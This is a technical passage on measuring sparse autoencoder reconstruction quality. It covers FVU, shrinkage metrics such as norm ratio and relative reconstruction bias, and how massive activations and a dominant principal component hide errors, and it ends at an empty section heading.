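The identity extends exactly to pooled FVU. Imagine joining all the centred activations end to end into one very long vector, and doing the same with their reconstructions, measured from the same mean. The squared length of the difference is the total squared error, and the squared length of the first vector is the total squared distance from the mean. Their ratio is pooled FVU, so

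pooled FVU = (1 − C²) + (S − C)²

Here S is the root-mean-square length of the reconstructions divided by that of the activations, and C is the cosine between the two joined vectors. C generally differs from the average of the individual cosines because it gives long activations more weight.

The formula also covers scores above 1, such as the FVU of 1.28 that Morelli and colleagues found when they applied their SAE to a fine-tuned copy of CLIP. If those reconstructions had the right root-mean-square length, C would be 0.36. If they were longer or shorter, C would be different, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

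Now suppose that the SAE's overall scale is already the best one, so that stretching or shrinking all the reconstructions by a common factor would not reduce the squared error. Then S equals C, the second term vanishes, and

EVR = S² = E‖x̂ − μ‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

If the reconstructions also have the same mean as the data, the numerator is their variance, so explained variance is the variance of the reconstructions as a fraction of the variance of the data. The same relation holds in ordinary regression. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes that for the best linear predictor, the variance of the predictions and the unexplained variance add up to the total variance.

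The relation requires only the right overall scale and mean, so it can hold for an SAE even though an SAE is not a linear predictor. A TopK SAE can reach both in training. Multiplying its encoder matrix and encoder offset by a constant multiplies every entry of z by that constant without changing which features are active, so training can adjust the overall scale. The decoder offset can remove any constant error. A well-trained TopK SAE should therefore nearly satisfy the relation on data like its training data. An L1 penalty would cause shrinkage, making the reconstructions even shorter.

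An FVU of 0.2 then implies that the reconstructions have a root-mean-square length of √0.8, or about 89% of the true value. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an FVU of 0.172 for a TopK SAE with 64 active features on CLIP's image embeddings, which would correspond to a length of about 91%. With 256 active features the FVU was 0.011, which would correspond to about 99%. These lengths are predicted from the scores, not measured. Zaigrajew and colleagues also remark that SAEs struggle with magnitude. Some of that difficulty would appear in any SAE that got the directions slightly wrong, even if it were otherwise trained perfectly.

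The 89% figure describes the whole dataset, and individual vectors can differ widely from it. Suppose an SAE reconstructs some tokens perfectly and outputs the dataset mean for the rest, and the failed tokens account for a fifth of the total squared distance from the mean. Its FVU is 0.2 and its root-mean-square length is 89%, even though no individual reconstruction is 11% too short.

The prediction also fails if the overall scale is not optimal. For example, if the errors were random noise unrelated to the activations, S² would be 1 + FVU, so at an FVU of 0.2 the reconstructions would be about 10% too long.

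### Centred length and raw length

So far, all lengths have been distances from the dataset mean, not from zero. The two lengths can behave very differently when the mean vector is long.

Suppose the mean activation has length 10 and every activation differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 1. Each activation then has a raw length of √101, or about 10.05. An SAE that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1, even though its outputs have 99.5% of the correct raw length and a cosine of 0.995 with the raw activations.

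If the SAE instead reconstructs each activation's difference from the mean in the right direction but at half the correct length, its FVU is 0.25. The raw vector is then only 0.4% too short, but its direction is off by about 2.8 degrees. So an error that is entirely in length when measured from the mean is almost entirely in direction when measured from zero. A network that normalises its inputs would therefore leave most of the error in place.

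The effect of a length error on FVU also depends on whether length is measured from the origin or from the mean. In this example, making the whole raw vector 10% too short, mean included, gives an FVU of 1.01, compared with 0.01 for shortening only the difference from the mean. FVU is therefore extremely sensitive to errors in raw length when the mean is long. SAEs seldom make this error, because the decoder adds its full offset b_pre no matter how weak the features are. If b_pre is close to the mean, weak features shorten only the part of the vector that varies between tokens.

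The mean accounts for less of the activations' length at layer 4 of Pythia-70M. Based on Heimersheim's results, its squared length is about 30% of the activations' average squared length, so always outputting the mean would reproduce about 55% of the root-mean-square raw length. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 and the best overall scale would reach 93% of the raw length and 89% of the centred length.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues state the raw version of this result in a footnote. If rescaling the reconstructions by a common factor cannot reduce the error, their mean squared norm equals that of the inputs minus the mean squared error. An imperfect SAE therefore produces vectors with a smaller mean squared norm than its inputs, even when there is no shrinkage. Some researchers centre their data before training, as in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, so comparing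 a norm from centred data with a raw norm from another paper would be misleading.

### The blind spot

FVU does respond to length. For any fixed direction, moving the length away from its best value always raises the error. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as its input, for example, has a relative error of at least 8.5², or about 72. This makes one published result hard to interpret. Naihin and Stambler report that their standard SAE reconstructs the longest quarter of tokens at 9.5 times the input norm, although its overall FVU is about 0.23. Tokens with an error that large could account for at most 0.3% of the weight in that score, but the longest quarter must account for at least 25% of the weight in pooled FVU. Either only some of those tokens have the extreme lengths, or the two figures come from different calculations. The paper's explanation is that the variance within that quarter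 is small compared with that of the whole dataset. This could account for the very poor explained variance reported for the quarter, but not for the ratio of 9.5.

FVU can hide a moderate error in length. A deviation of δ from the best overall scale adds only δ² to the score, so if an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 at its best scale, shortening its reconstructions by a further 5% of the true length raises the FVU to only 0.2025. Tripling the number of features in Shin and Kim's SAE improved its explained variance by about 0.012, and a deviation of 11% would cancel that gain. Correcting the length can even worsen the score, because the best scale is below the true one. FVU also doesn't distinguish errors in length from errors in direction, because a single number cannot determine both S and C.

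One further measurement on the same vectors is enough to separate them. Given pooled FVU and the length ratio S, the cosine follows from

C = (1 + S² − FVU) / 2S

An FVU of 0.04 can come from a reconstruction with a length ratio of 0.8 and a cosine of 1, or from one with a length ratio of 1 and a cosine of 0.98.

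## Measures of length error: norm ratio and relative reconstruction bias

The norm ratio and the relative reconstruction bias became the usual measures of length error through work on shrinkage, the shortening that an L1 penalty causes. Wright and Sharkey described the problem in their 2024 post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. The post cites an earlier experiment on Pythia-70M, in which replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

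### How an L1 penalty shortens a reconstruction

Take an SAE with a single feature, whose decoder column has length 1, and an input that lies exactly along that column with strength c. If the encoder gives the feature a strength of f, the squared error is (c − f)² and the penalty is λf. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, λ − 2(c − f), is zero:

f = c − λ/2

Lowering f slightly below c adds almost nothing to the squared error but reduces the penalty by λ per unit of strength, so some shortening always lowers the total loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of c = 1 and λ = 1, for which the best output is 1/2 even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. If c is less than λ/2, the best f is zero.

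The shortfall of λ/2 is the same for strong and weak features, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. Shrinkage therefore causes an error in direction as well as in length. If an input contains two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 1, and λ is 1, the best outputs are 2.5 and 0.5. The vector's length falls from 3.16 to 2.55, a loss of 19%, and its direction turns by about 7 degrees towards the stronger feature.

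With λ fixed, the formula implies that layers with longer activations should have reconstructions closer in length to their inputs, because f/c equals 1 − λ/(2c), which approaches 1 as c grows. Readers of the post, which also circulated as *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, suggested the opposite because stronger features incur a larger penalty. Readers also asked whether one could simply add the missing constant back. That works for an isolated feature, but the constant changes when active features overlap. If two active features have directions with a cosine of 0.5, each falls short by λ/3 instead of λ/2.

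The LASSO, a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, has the same bias. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat an SAE's encoder as a one-step approximation to the LASSO solution. On Pythia-70M, their plain L1 SAEs lost up to about 25% of the magnitude with around 22 active features per token. They attribute the size of the loss to correlated features, which only a large penalty could suppress.

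### Two definitions

The norm ratio is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input, ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖. Some tools average this ratio over tokens, while others divide the average reconstruction length by the average input length. The second method gives 138/149, or about 0.93, for the Gemma Scope SAE listed on Neuronpedia.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a measure that would respond to the penalty alone. They defined the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error. To find it, multiply every reconstruction by a common factor t and expand the square:

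E‖t x̂ − x‖² = t² E‖x̂‖² − 2t E[x·x̂] + E‖x‖²

This is a quadratic in t, with its minimum at t = E[x·x̂] / E‖x̂‖². Dividing by γ is the same as multiplying by t, so γ is the reciprocal:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x·x̂]

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the derivation line by line. They also rewrite the denominator using the identity 2x·x̂ = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − ‖x − x̂‖², which gives a form that needs only three averages:

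γ = 2E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²)

For a single vector, γ equals the norm ratio divided by the cosine. In the earlier example, where x is (10, 0) and x̂ is (4, 3), the squared length of x̂ is 25 and the dot product is 40, so γ is 0.625. Dividing x̂ by 0.625 gives (6.4, 4.8), which has 80% of the length of x, the length that minimizes squared error at a cosine of 0.8. For a whole dataset, γ is the ratio of the root-mean-square length of the reconstructions to that of the inputs, divided by the cosine between all the reconstructions concatenated into one vector and all the inputs concatenated into another.

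Sam Marks found an error in the first published definition of γ. The paper defined γ as the best factor for scaling the inputs to match the reconstructions, and assumed that its reciprocal was the best factor for scaling the reconstructions to match the inputs. Marks pointed out that if x and x̂ are almost perpendicular, both factors are just above zero, so they cannot be reciprocals. He was also puzzled that the paper's graph showed no shrinkage for the new SAEs, because under the printed definition almost any imperfect SAE should show some.

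The researchers replied that they had meant the present definition but had rearranged it incorrectly. They had also made a second mistake in the expression behind the graph, where they used the error after rescaling instead of the error before rescaling. This makes no difference when γ is 1 and very little when γ is close to 1. They corrected both equations and redrew the graph, and their conclusion did not change.

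### Why the measures disagree

The norm ratio compares a reconstruction's length with the true length. γ compares the reconstruction's length with the best length for its direction, which is shorter than the true length whenever the direction is wrong. The table gives both measures for four reconstructions of a single vector.

| Cosine | Norm ratio | γ | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
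| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.198 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.20 |

At a cosine of 0.9, a reconstruction with 90% of the true length has a γ of 1, because no rescaling would reduce its error. A reconstruction with the full length has a γ of 1.11, so it is too long by this measure.

Shah had this difference in mind when he defended γ, and he expected the norm ratio to be below 1 even for an SAE without shrinkage. γ leaves out the shortening that any imperfect reconstruction needs, so it is better for deciding whether a training method causes shrinkage.

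The norm ratio is more useful than γ to someone who puts reconstructions back into the model and wants to know their length. When γ is 1, the vectors could still be 5% or 50% too short, depending on their directions. O'Neill and colleagues describe γ as the extent to which the decoder underestimates the input norm, but the norm ratio is what measures this. The case for γ is also weaker for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, since squared error is not their main training target.

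γ also shows how much accuracy a single rescaling could recover. As a fraction of the mean squared length of the inputs, the recoverable error is the squared cosine times (γ − 1)². A γ of 0.98 therefore costs at most 0.0004, and a γ of 0.8 at most 0.04. On centred vectors these are also the amounts by which rescaling would improve explained variance.

Both measures can miss shrinkage in raw activations that have a long mean vector. In the earlier example with a mean of length 10, halving every difference from the mean gives a γ of 0.9975 on raw vectors but 0.5 on centred ones. The effect is smaller at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, where the mean is shorter relative to the activations. Halving every difference from the mean there would give a γ of about 0.73 and a norm ratio of about 0.69.

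### Which SAEs shrink

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used γ to test the Gated SAE, which they designed to prevent shrinkage. In a plain SAE, the encoder's output determines both which features are active and how strong they are, and the L1 penalty acts on both. A Gated SAE uses a gate to switch each feature on or off and computes the feature's strength separately. The L1 penalty applies only to the values that determine the gate.

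They trained both kinds on the activations of a one-layer language model, varying λ. γ stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For plain SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as λ rose and fewer features were active. The result also held on Pythia-2.8B, a much larger model. A typical Gated SAE needed about half as many active features as a plain one to preserve the model's performance equally well.

The researchers froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. They concluded that the L1 penalty also makes the SAE learn worse directions, which adjusting the strengths afterward cannot fix.

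Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, measured γ for SAEs trained on two small language models, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. Both models have the same architecture, with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and the SAEs read the residual stream after the sixth layer. The researchers trained more than 500 plain and Gated SAEs for each game, some of each type with a method called p-annealing.

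This method replaces the sum of the strengths with the sum of their p-th powers and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty pulls on a feature of strength 10 about a sixth as hard as on one of strength 1. An L1 penalty pulls equally on both, so this method shrinks strong features less.

Both p-annealing and gating brought γ closer to 1 than the plain method did, by similar amounts. γ also differed by game, at about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the models or the data may explain the difference, but did not test which. The chess model was trained on games between people, and the Othello model on random legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues also found that γ was unstable when almost no features were active. The reconstruction is then little more than the decoder's offset, so if that offset is short, γ is a ratio of two small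 numbers.

Their plain SAEs also differ from the single-feature example in that the loss, as written in the paper, adds the penalty to the length of the error rather than to its square. With one feature and λ below 1, this loss causes no shrinkage unless there is error that the feature cannot remove. The same λ can therefore cause different amounts of shrinkage in papers that use different forms of the loss.

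Newer kinds of SAE mostly avoid the problem. JumpReLU SAEs, for example, penalise the number of active features rather than their strengths, so the penalty does not push those strengths down. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs. γ was close to 1 for both sets, although the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance on medical text. SAEs with γ near 1 can therefore still differ greatly in reconstruction quality.

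A penalty designed to avoid shrinkage can still cause some. Chaudhry and colleagues propose an SAE that penalises consistently active features less, but it also penalises the square of every feature's strength. On Pythia-70M, with about 128 active features, this SAE had a shrinkage score of 0.876, where 1 means no shrinkage. A TopK SAE, which has no penalty on strength, scored 0.954.

If these scores are norm ratios, they can be compared with the square root of the explained variance. When reconstructions have the best overall scale, the ratio of their root-mean-square length to the true length should be at least this square root. For the TopK SAE, the square root is 0.951, almost exactly its score, so imperfect directions alone could explain its short reconstructions. For the proposed SAE, it is 0.924, well above the score of 0.876, which suggests that the penalties shorten its reconstructions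 further.

### What SAEBench reports

SAEBench now reports both measures. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) lists four "shrinkage metrics" in SAEBench's output: the average input norm, the average output norm, their ratio and the relative reconstruction bias. The output also includes two values for explained variance, one of which is labelled as using an old, incorrect formula. For a Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream, the current formula gives 0.867 and the old one 0.734. The old formula is presumably the per-token version that Heimersheim had asked the developers to change.

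Gupte and colleagues tested whether existing SAEs still work after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They pruned half the weights in the main parts of Gemma-2-2B and compared the Gemma Scope SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. The table gives their results at layer 12 for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

| SAE | Cosine | Norm ratio | γ |
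|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, residual stream | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.996 |
| Gemma Scope, attention | 0.893 | 0.903 | 1.014 |
| Gemma Scope, MLP | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.988 |
| Retrained, residual stream | 0.938 | 1.031 | 1.094 |
| Retrained, attention | 0.930 | 0.875 | 0.945 |
| Retrained, MLP | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.973 |

The Gemma Scope reconstructions are 9% to 22% shorter than the original activations by the norm ratio, but by γ all three SAEs are within 1.5% of the scale that minimizes squared error. These results are consistent because a reconstruction with an error in direction has the lowest squared error when it is shorter than the original, and the measured shortening is about the right amount. In every row, dividing the norm ratio by γ gives the cosine to within about 0.01, so the formula for a single vector works well for these averages.

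The retrained SAE on the residual stream has the opposite fault. Its reconstructions are about 3% longer than the original vectors, but given their direction, squared error would be lowest if they were about 6% shorter than the originals. Dividing them all by 1.094 would reduce the error without changing which features are active. Explained variance doesn't show this problem, since it is higher for this SAE (0.883) than for the Gemma Scope SAE (0.867). The retrained SAE is also barely sparse, with about 4,659 active features per token compared with 82 for the Gemma Scope SAE.

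### Refitting the strengths

Neither measure tests individual features. Gao and colleagues proposed a more direct test of shrinkage, which keeps the features an SAE selects for each input and refits their strengths to minimise the squared error. If the original strengths were already the best ones, refitting would not reduce the error.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this test on a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. One of the two SAEs used an L1 penalty and the other used TopK, and each had about four active features per input. Bal kept the decoders and the selected features fixed and refitted the strengths on 5,000 new activations.

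| SAE | Reduction in squared error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 SAE's strengths rose by almost a quarter on average, which is direct evidence of shrinkage. The 91% reduction in error is weaker evidence, because refitting also removed 65% of the error from an SAE that had no penalty on strength. An encoder that computes every strength in one step rarely finds the best values for each input, with or without a penalty.

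Correcting the strengths helped only a little in the experiment on frozen SAEs by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but their method allowed far less improvement than Bal's. They learned one scale and one offset per feature and applied them to every input, while Bal chose new strengths for each input. They also judged success by the language model's predictions, not by squared error. Bal's artificial model is much simpler than a language model, so the 91% figure may not carry over to one.

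### Errors that cancel in an average

In the TopK result, refitting hardly changed the average strength but removed almost two-thirds of the squared error. Some strengths must have been too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled in the average.

The average norm ratio and γ can each equal 1 when individual lengths are wrong, because reconstructions that are too long can offset ones that are too short. Suppose that an SAE gets the directions of two equally long vectors right, but makes one reconstruction 20% too long and the other 20% too short. The average norm ratio is exactly 1, and γ is 1.04. If the second reconstruction is 40% too short instead, γ is exactly 1 and the average norm ratio is 0.9. In each case only one measure is 1, and a reader who saw only that one could conclude that the lengths were right.

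When vectors differ in length, γ gives most weight to the longest, much as pooled FVU does. Overshoot on a few very long vectors can therefore offset shrinkage on many ordinary ones, and only separate values for vectors of different lengths would reveal this.

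## How large-norm tokens and one dominant direction hide errors

In many models, a few tokens have activations far longer than the rest. Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8% of activations at two layers of the language model Qwen3-8B are more than 20 times the median length. Pooled FVU weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so tokens like these can account for nearly all of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs them well then gets a high explained variance almost regardless of its errors on the other 99%.

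### Massive activations

The extra length comes from a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found coordinate values up to 100,000 times as large as others. They called these individual values, not the whole vectors, massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in only two coordinates, and only on the first token of a text and on its first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the input.

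The model relies on these values even though they carry little information. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which setting them to zero severely damaged the model, but replacing them with their average did little harm. They work like a constant added to the model's computation.

One effect of that constant is the attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines as a token that attracts a lot of attention but carries little meaning. When the model normalises a vector with a few huge coordinates, it divides every coordinate by a very large norm, which shrinks the ordinary ones almost to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that tokens with massive activations therefore enter the attention layer as nearly identical vectors, whatever word they stand for. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large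 Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive values to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward layer. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer's output contains massive activations.

Large image models produce exceptionally long vectors for some patches, mostly in uninformative background areas. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reviews evidence that these patches lose local detail, such as their position, and hold information about the whole image instead.

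### How a few tokens create a dominant direction

Massive activations occur in the same coordinates each time, so the long vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose every token has content of length 1, spread over many directions, and one token in a hundred also has a component of length 100 along a fixed direction perpendicular to the content. The variance along the fixed direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, and the variance of the content is 1. The fixed direction therefore accounts for 99% of the variance, even though only one token in a hundred has a component along it.

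The direction along which a set of vectors varies most is its first principal component, or PC1. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the vectors that enter the first layer, 93% after the fourth layer and 6% after the model's final normalisation. Training creates this dominance, since PC1 never accounts for more than about 5% of the variance in untrained copies of the model.

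In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 also correlates at about 0.9998 with the length (norm) of its activation vector. In a model like this, pooled FVU mostly measures how accurately the SAE reproduces the lengths of the longest vectors.

### Splitting the score along PC1

The error vector x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of these parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of x − μ, the activation's difference from the mean. Adding up the squares over all tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

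FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, and FVU_PC1 is the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1. Content FVU is the same ratio for all the other directions together. If the SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. In the example above, w₁ is 0.99 and the factor is 100. An SAE that left 30% of the content variance unexplained would have a total FVU of 0.003, or an explained variance of 0.997. Even a method that reproduced only PC1 would have an explained variance of 0.99.

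Explained variance hides errors in the length of ordinary tokens in the same way. If the SAE reproduced PC1 exactly but made all content 20% too short, then 99% of the reconstructions would be 20% shorter than their inputs. Content FVU would be 0.04 and total FVU 0.0004, so the explained variance would be 0.9996.

Per-token FVU weights every token equally, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example, the rare long vectors shift the dataset mean by 1 along the fixed direction. This offset adds to the variation in content and doubles an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean. If 30% of the content variance is unexplained, per-token FVU would be about 0.15. That is half the content FVU of 0.30, though much closer to it than the pooled value of 0.003.

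### Ten language models and an image model

To measure the effect, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had coordinates and was trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They compared total and content FVU on held-out text for nine of the models. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total squared error, and the measured ratios matched the dominance factor to within 0.2%. The table gives results for seven of the nine models.

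| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

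Total FVU is a poor basis for comparing SAEs across models. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance, the best score in the table by a wide margin, but reproducing PC1 alone would explain 99.89%. These SAEs leave 33% of the content variance unexplained, the worst score in the table. The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B have the highest total FVU, yet their content FVU is lower than that of the SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

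Within one layer of one model, the dominance factor is the same for every SAE that reproduces PC1 well, so total FVU still ranks those SAEs correctly, but the differences are very small. An improved SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B reduced content FVU by a third, from 0.330 to 0.218, which raised explained variance only from 0.99963 to 0.99976. Both values round to 1.000 at three decimal places.

The effect also occurs in DINOv2, an image model, where PC1 holds 96% of the variance among patches. The SAEs explained 99% of the total variance but only 66% of the content variance. Delisle and Tan repeated the measurement on a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that the model can use for storage in place of background patches. PC1's share fell to 4%, and the SAEs explained 57% of the total variance and 56% of the content variance. The SAEs therefore look far worse on the version with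 registers when judged by total explained variance, although their explained content variance fell by only 10 percentage points. The experiment used only 512 training images, so its exact values may not hold for SAEs trained at full scale.

### Training an SAE without PC1

Leaving out the first token of each text is not enough for every model, because massive activations also occur at other tokens. It reduces PC1's share from 97% to between 3% and 4% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

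Delisle and Tan instead subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to the reconstruction before returning it to the model. They call this a bypass. The model still receives the PC1 component, which its predictions depend on. When they replaced each token's value along PC1 with the overall average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

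The bypass reduced content FVU by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 4.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only by 0.8% to 2.2% for the other seven models. Putting reconstructions into a model normally makes its predictions worse, and the bypass reduced this damage by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% for the rest. Part of the gain comes from storing one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When the bypass used 63 active features plus that number, matching the standard SAE's total of 64, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in content FVU for Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% for three other models. For DINOv2, the bypass lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333.

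In the three models where these features were counted, on tokens with massive activations the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to reconstruct PC1, which left almost none for the content. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass reduced the average squared error outside PC1 from 21,004 to 2,506 on these tokens, and from 1,167 to 989 on ordinary tokens.

An SAE uses so many features for one direction because TopK does not penalise their strengths. A single feature pointing along PC1 with strength 100 adds a vector of length 100 in that direction. Two features tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides of PC1, each with strength 100, add up to the same vector because their sideways parts cancel. Training does not push the SAE towards the simpler solution, and repeated runs arrive at different combinations. In the five most affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt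 the model most had no counterpart in a second run.

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, but it helps here because the tilted pair has twice the total strength of the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in content FVU. The bypass raised that share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Neither total nor content FVU shows that the most important features are unstable.

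### The same SAE on differently prepared data

How much massive activations affect the score also depends on whether researchers rescale the vectors first. Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each token's activation to length 1. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found a content-to-total ratio of 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones. Rescaling gives a very long vector about as much weight as any other, so the longest 1% of tokens can no longer account for nearly all the variance.

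Evaluating SAEs on rescaled vectors measures content reconstruction more fairly, but training on them does not necessarily improve it. In a separate experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs trained on activations rescaled this way had a content FVU of 0.47 after conversion back to the original lengths, compared with 0.32 for standard SAEs.

Most public SAEs have much smaller ratios than the SAEs trained for the ten-model comparison. The median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, the GPT-2 SAEs and Llama Scope (a similar release for Llama-3.1-8B), and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. The Gemma and Llama evaluations leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, where massive activations often occur. Individual layers can differ from the median. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio is 1.56, and one SAE there has a total FVU of 0.18 and a content FVU of 0.28.

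Explained variance also depends on the length of the text samples. A public SAE for Pythia-160M had an explained variance of 0.976 on samples of 128 tokens and 0.881 on samples of 2,049 tokens, although its content FVU was slightly lower on the long samples (0.178, compared with 0.194 on the short ones). Every sample has one first token, so first tokens make up about 0.8% of the short samples but only 0.05% of the long ones, and PC1's share of the variance falls from 88% to 33%.

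#### Filtering out extreme tokens

Qwen Scope, a public release of SAEs for the Qwen models, excludes activations with extreme norms from training. Its developers do not specify the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At two of the three layers they tested in Qwen3-8B, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens. The table shows the effect on SAEs with 50 active features.

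| Layer | Tokens | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | Extreme norms removed | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | All | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Extreme norms removed | 0.329 | 0.337 |

At layer 7, including the extreme tokens lowers the explained variance from a reasonable score to one worse than the constant guess. At layer 18, including them raises it from 0.67 to 0.78, even though the squared error in the content becomes about 21 times the content variance. The score rises because PC1 holds 99.1% of the variance and the SAE reproduces PC1 on those tokens with an error of about 4%. Removing 0.8% of the tokens can therefore move the score in either direction.

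Filtering out extreme tokens is reasonable for studying ordinary ones, but the resulting SAE cannot safely replace the activations of a whole text. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 without the extreme tokens, total FVU on ordinary tokens fell slightly, from 0.0944 to 0.0930. On all tokens, however, total FVU was 3.5, and GPT-2's prediction loss with the reconstructions was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs. Reports of scores on filtered data should state the cutoff and, if the reconstructions will be put back into the model, how the SAE performs on the excluded tokens.

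*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead trains separate SAEs on three groups of DINOv2 tokens: the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, ordinary patches, and registers. It divides each group's vectors by that group's own constant. Each SAE's explained variance covers only its own group, so the high-norm patches cannot dominate the score for ordinary ones.

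#### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data along each principal component so that all directions have roughly equal variance. Training an SAE on whitened data therefore penalizes a small error in a low-variance direction as much as a proportionally larger error along PC1. After training, researchers reverse the rescaling to measure the error in the original activations.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced content FVU from 0.323 to 0.196 but increased total FVU from 0.00040 to 0.00096. The model's prediction loss was 2.465 with the whitened SAE's reconstructions and 2.505 with the standard SAE's. Someone choosing by total FVU would have rejected the SAE that preserved the model's predictions better. The bypass achieved a similar content FVU (0.202) and the same loss while reducing total FVU.

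Content FVU is not a perfect guide to the model's performance either. On GPT-2, whitening reduced content FVU from 0.137 to 0.134, but the prediction loss rose from 4.11 to 4.14.

### Errors on tokens of different lengths

SAEs make consistently larger errors on some tokens than on others, and massive activations are an extreme case. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted the squared error on each token from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, these predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error in most layers. The researchers excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations at the start cannot explain the result. Some of the predictability may reflect length, since longer activations tend to leave larger errors. Larger SAEs also made their largest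 errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

A single average hides this kind of variation, which is a reason to report scores separately for tokens with different vector lengths. Naihin and Stambler did this for a standard SAE and for a new design meant to make the choice of features depend less on length.

#### The cosine-scored encoder

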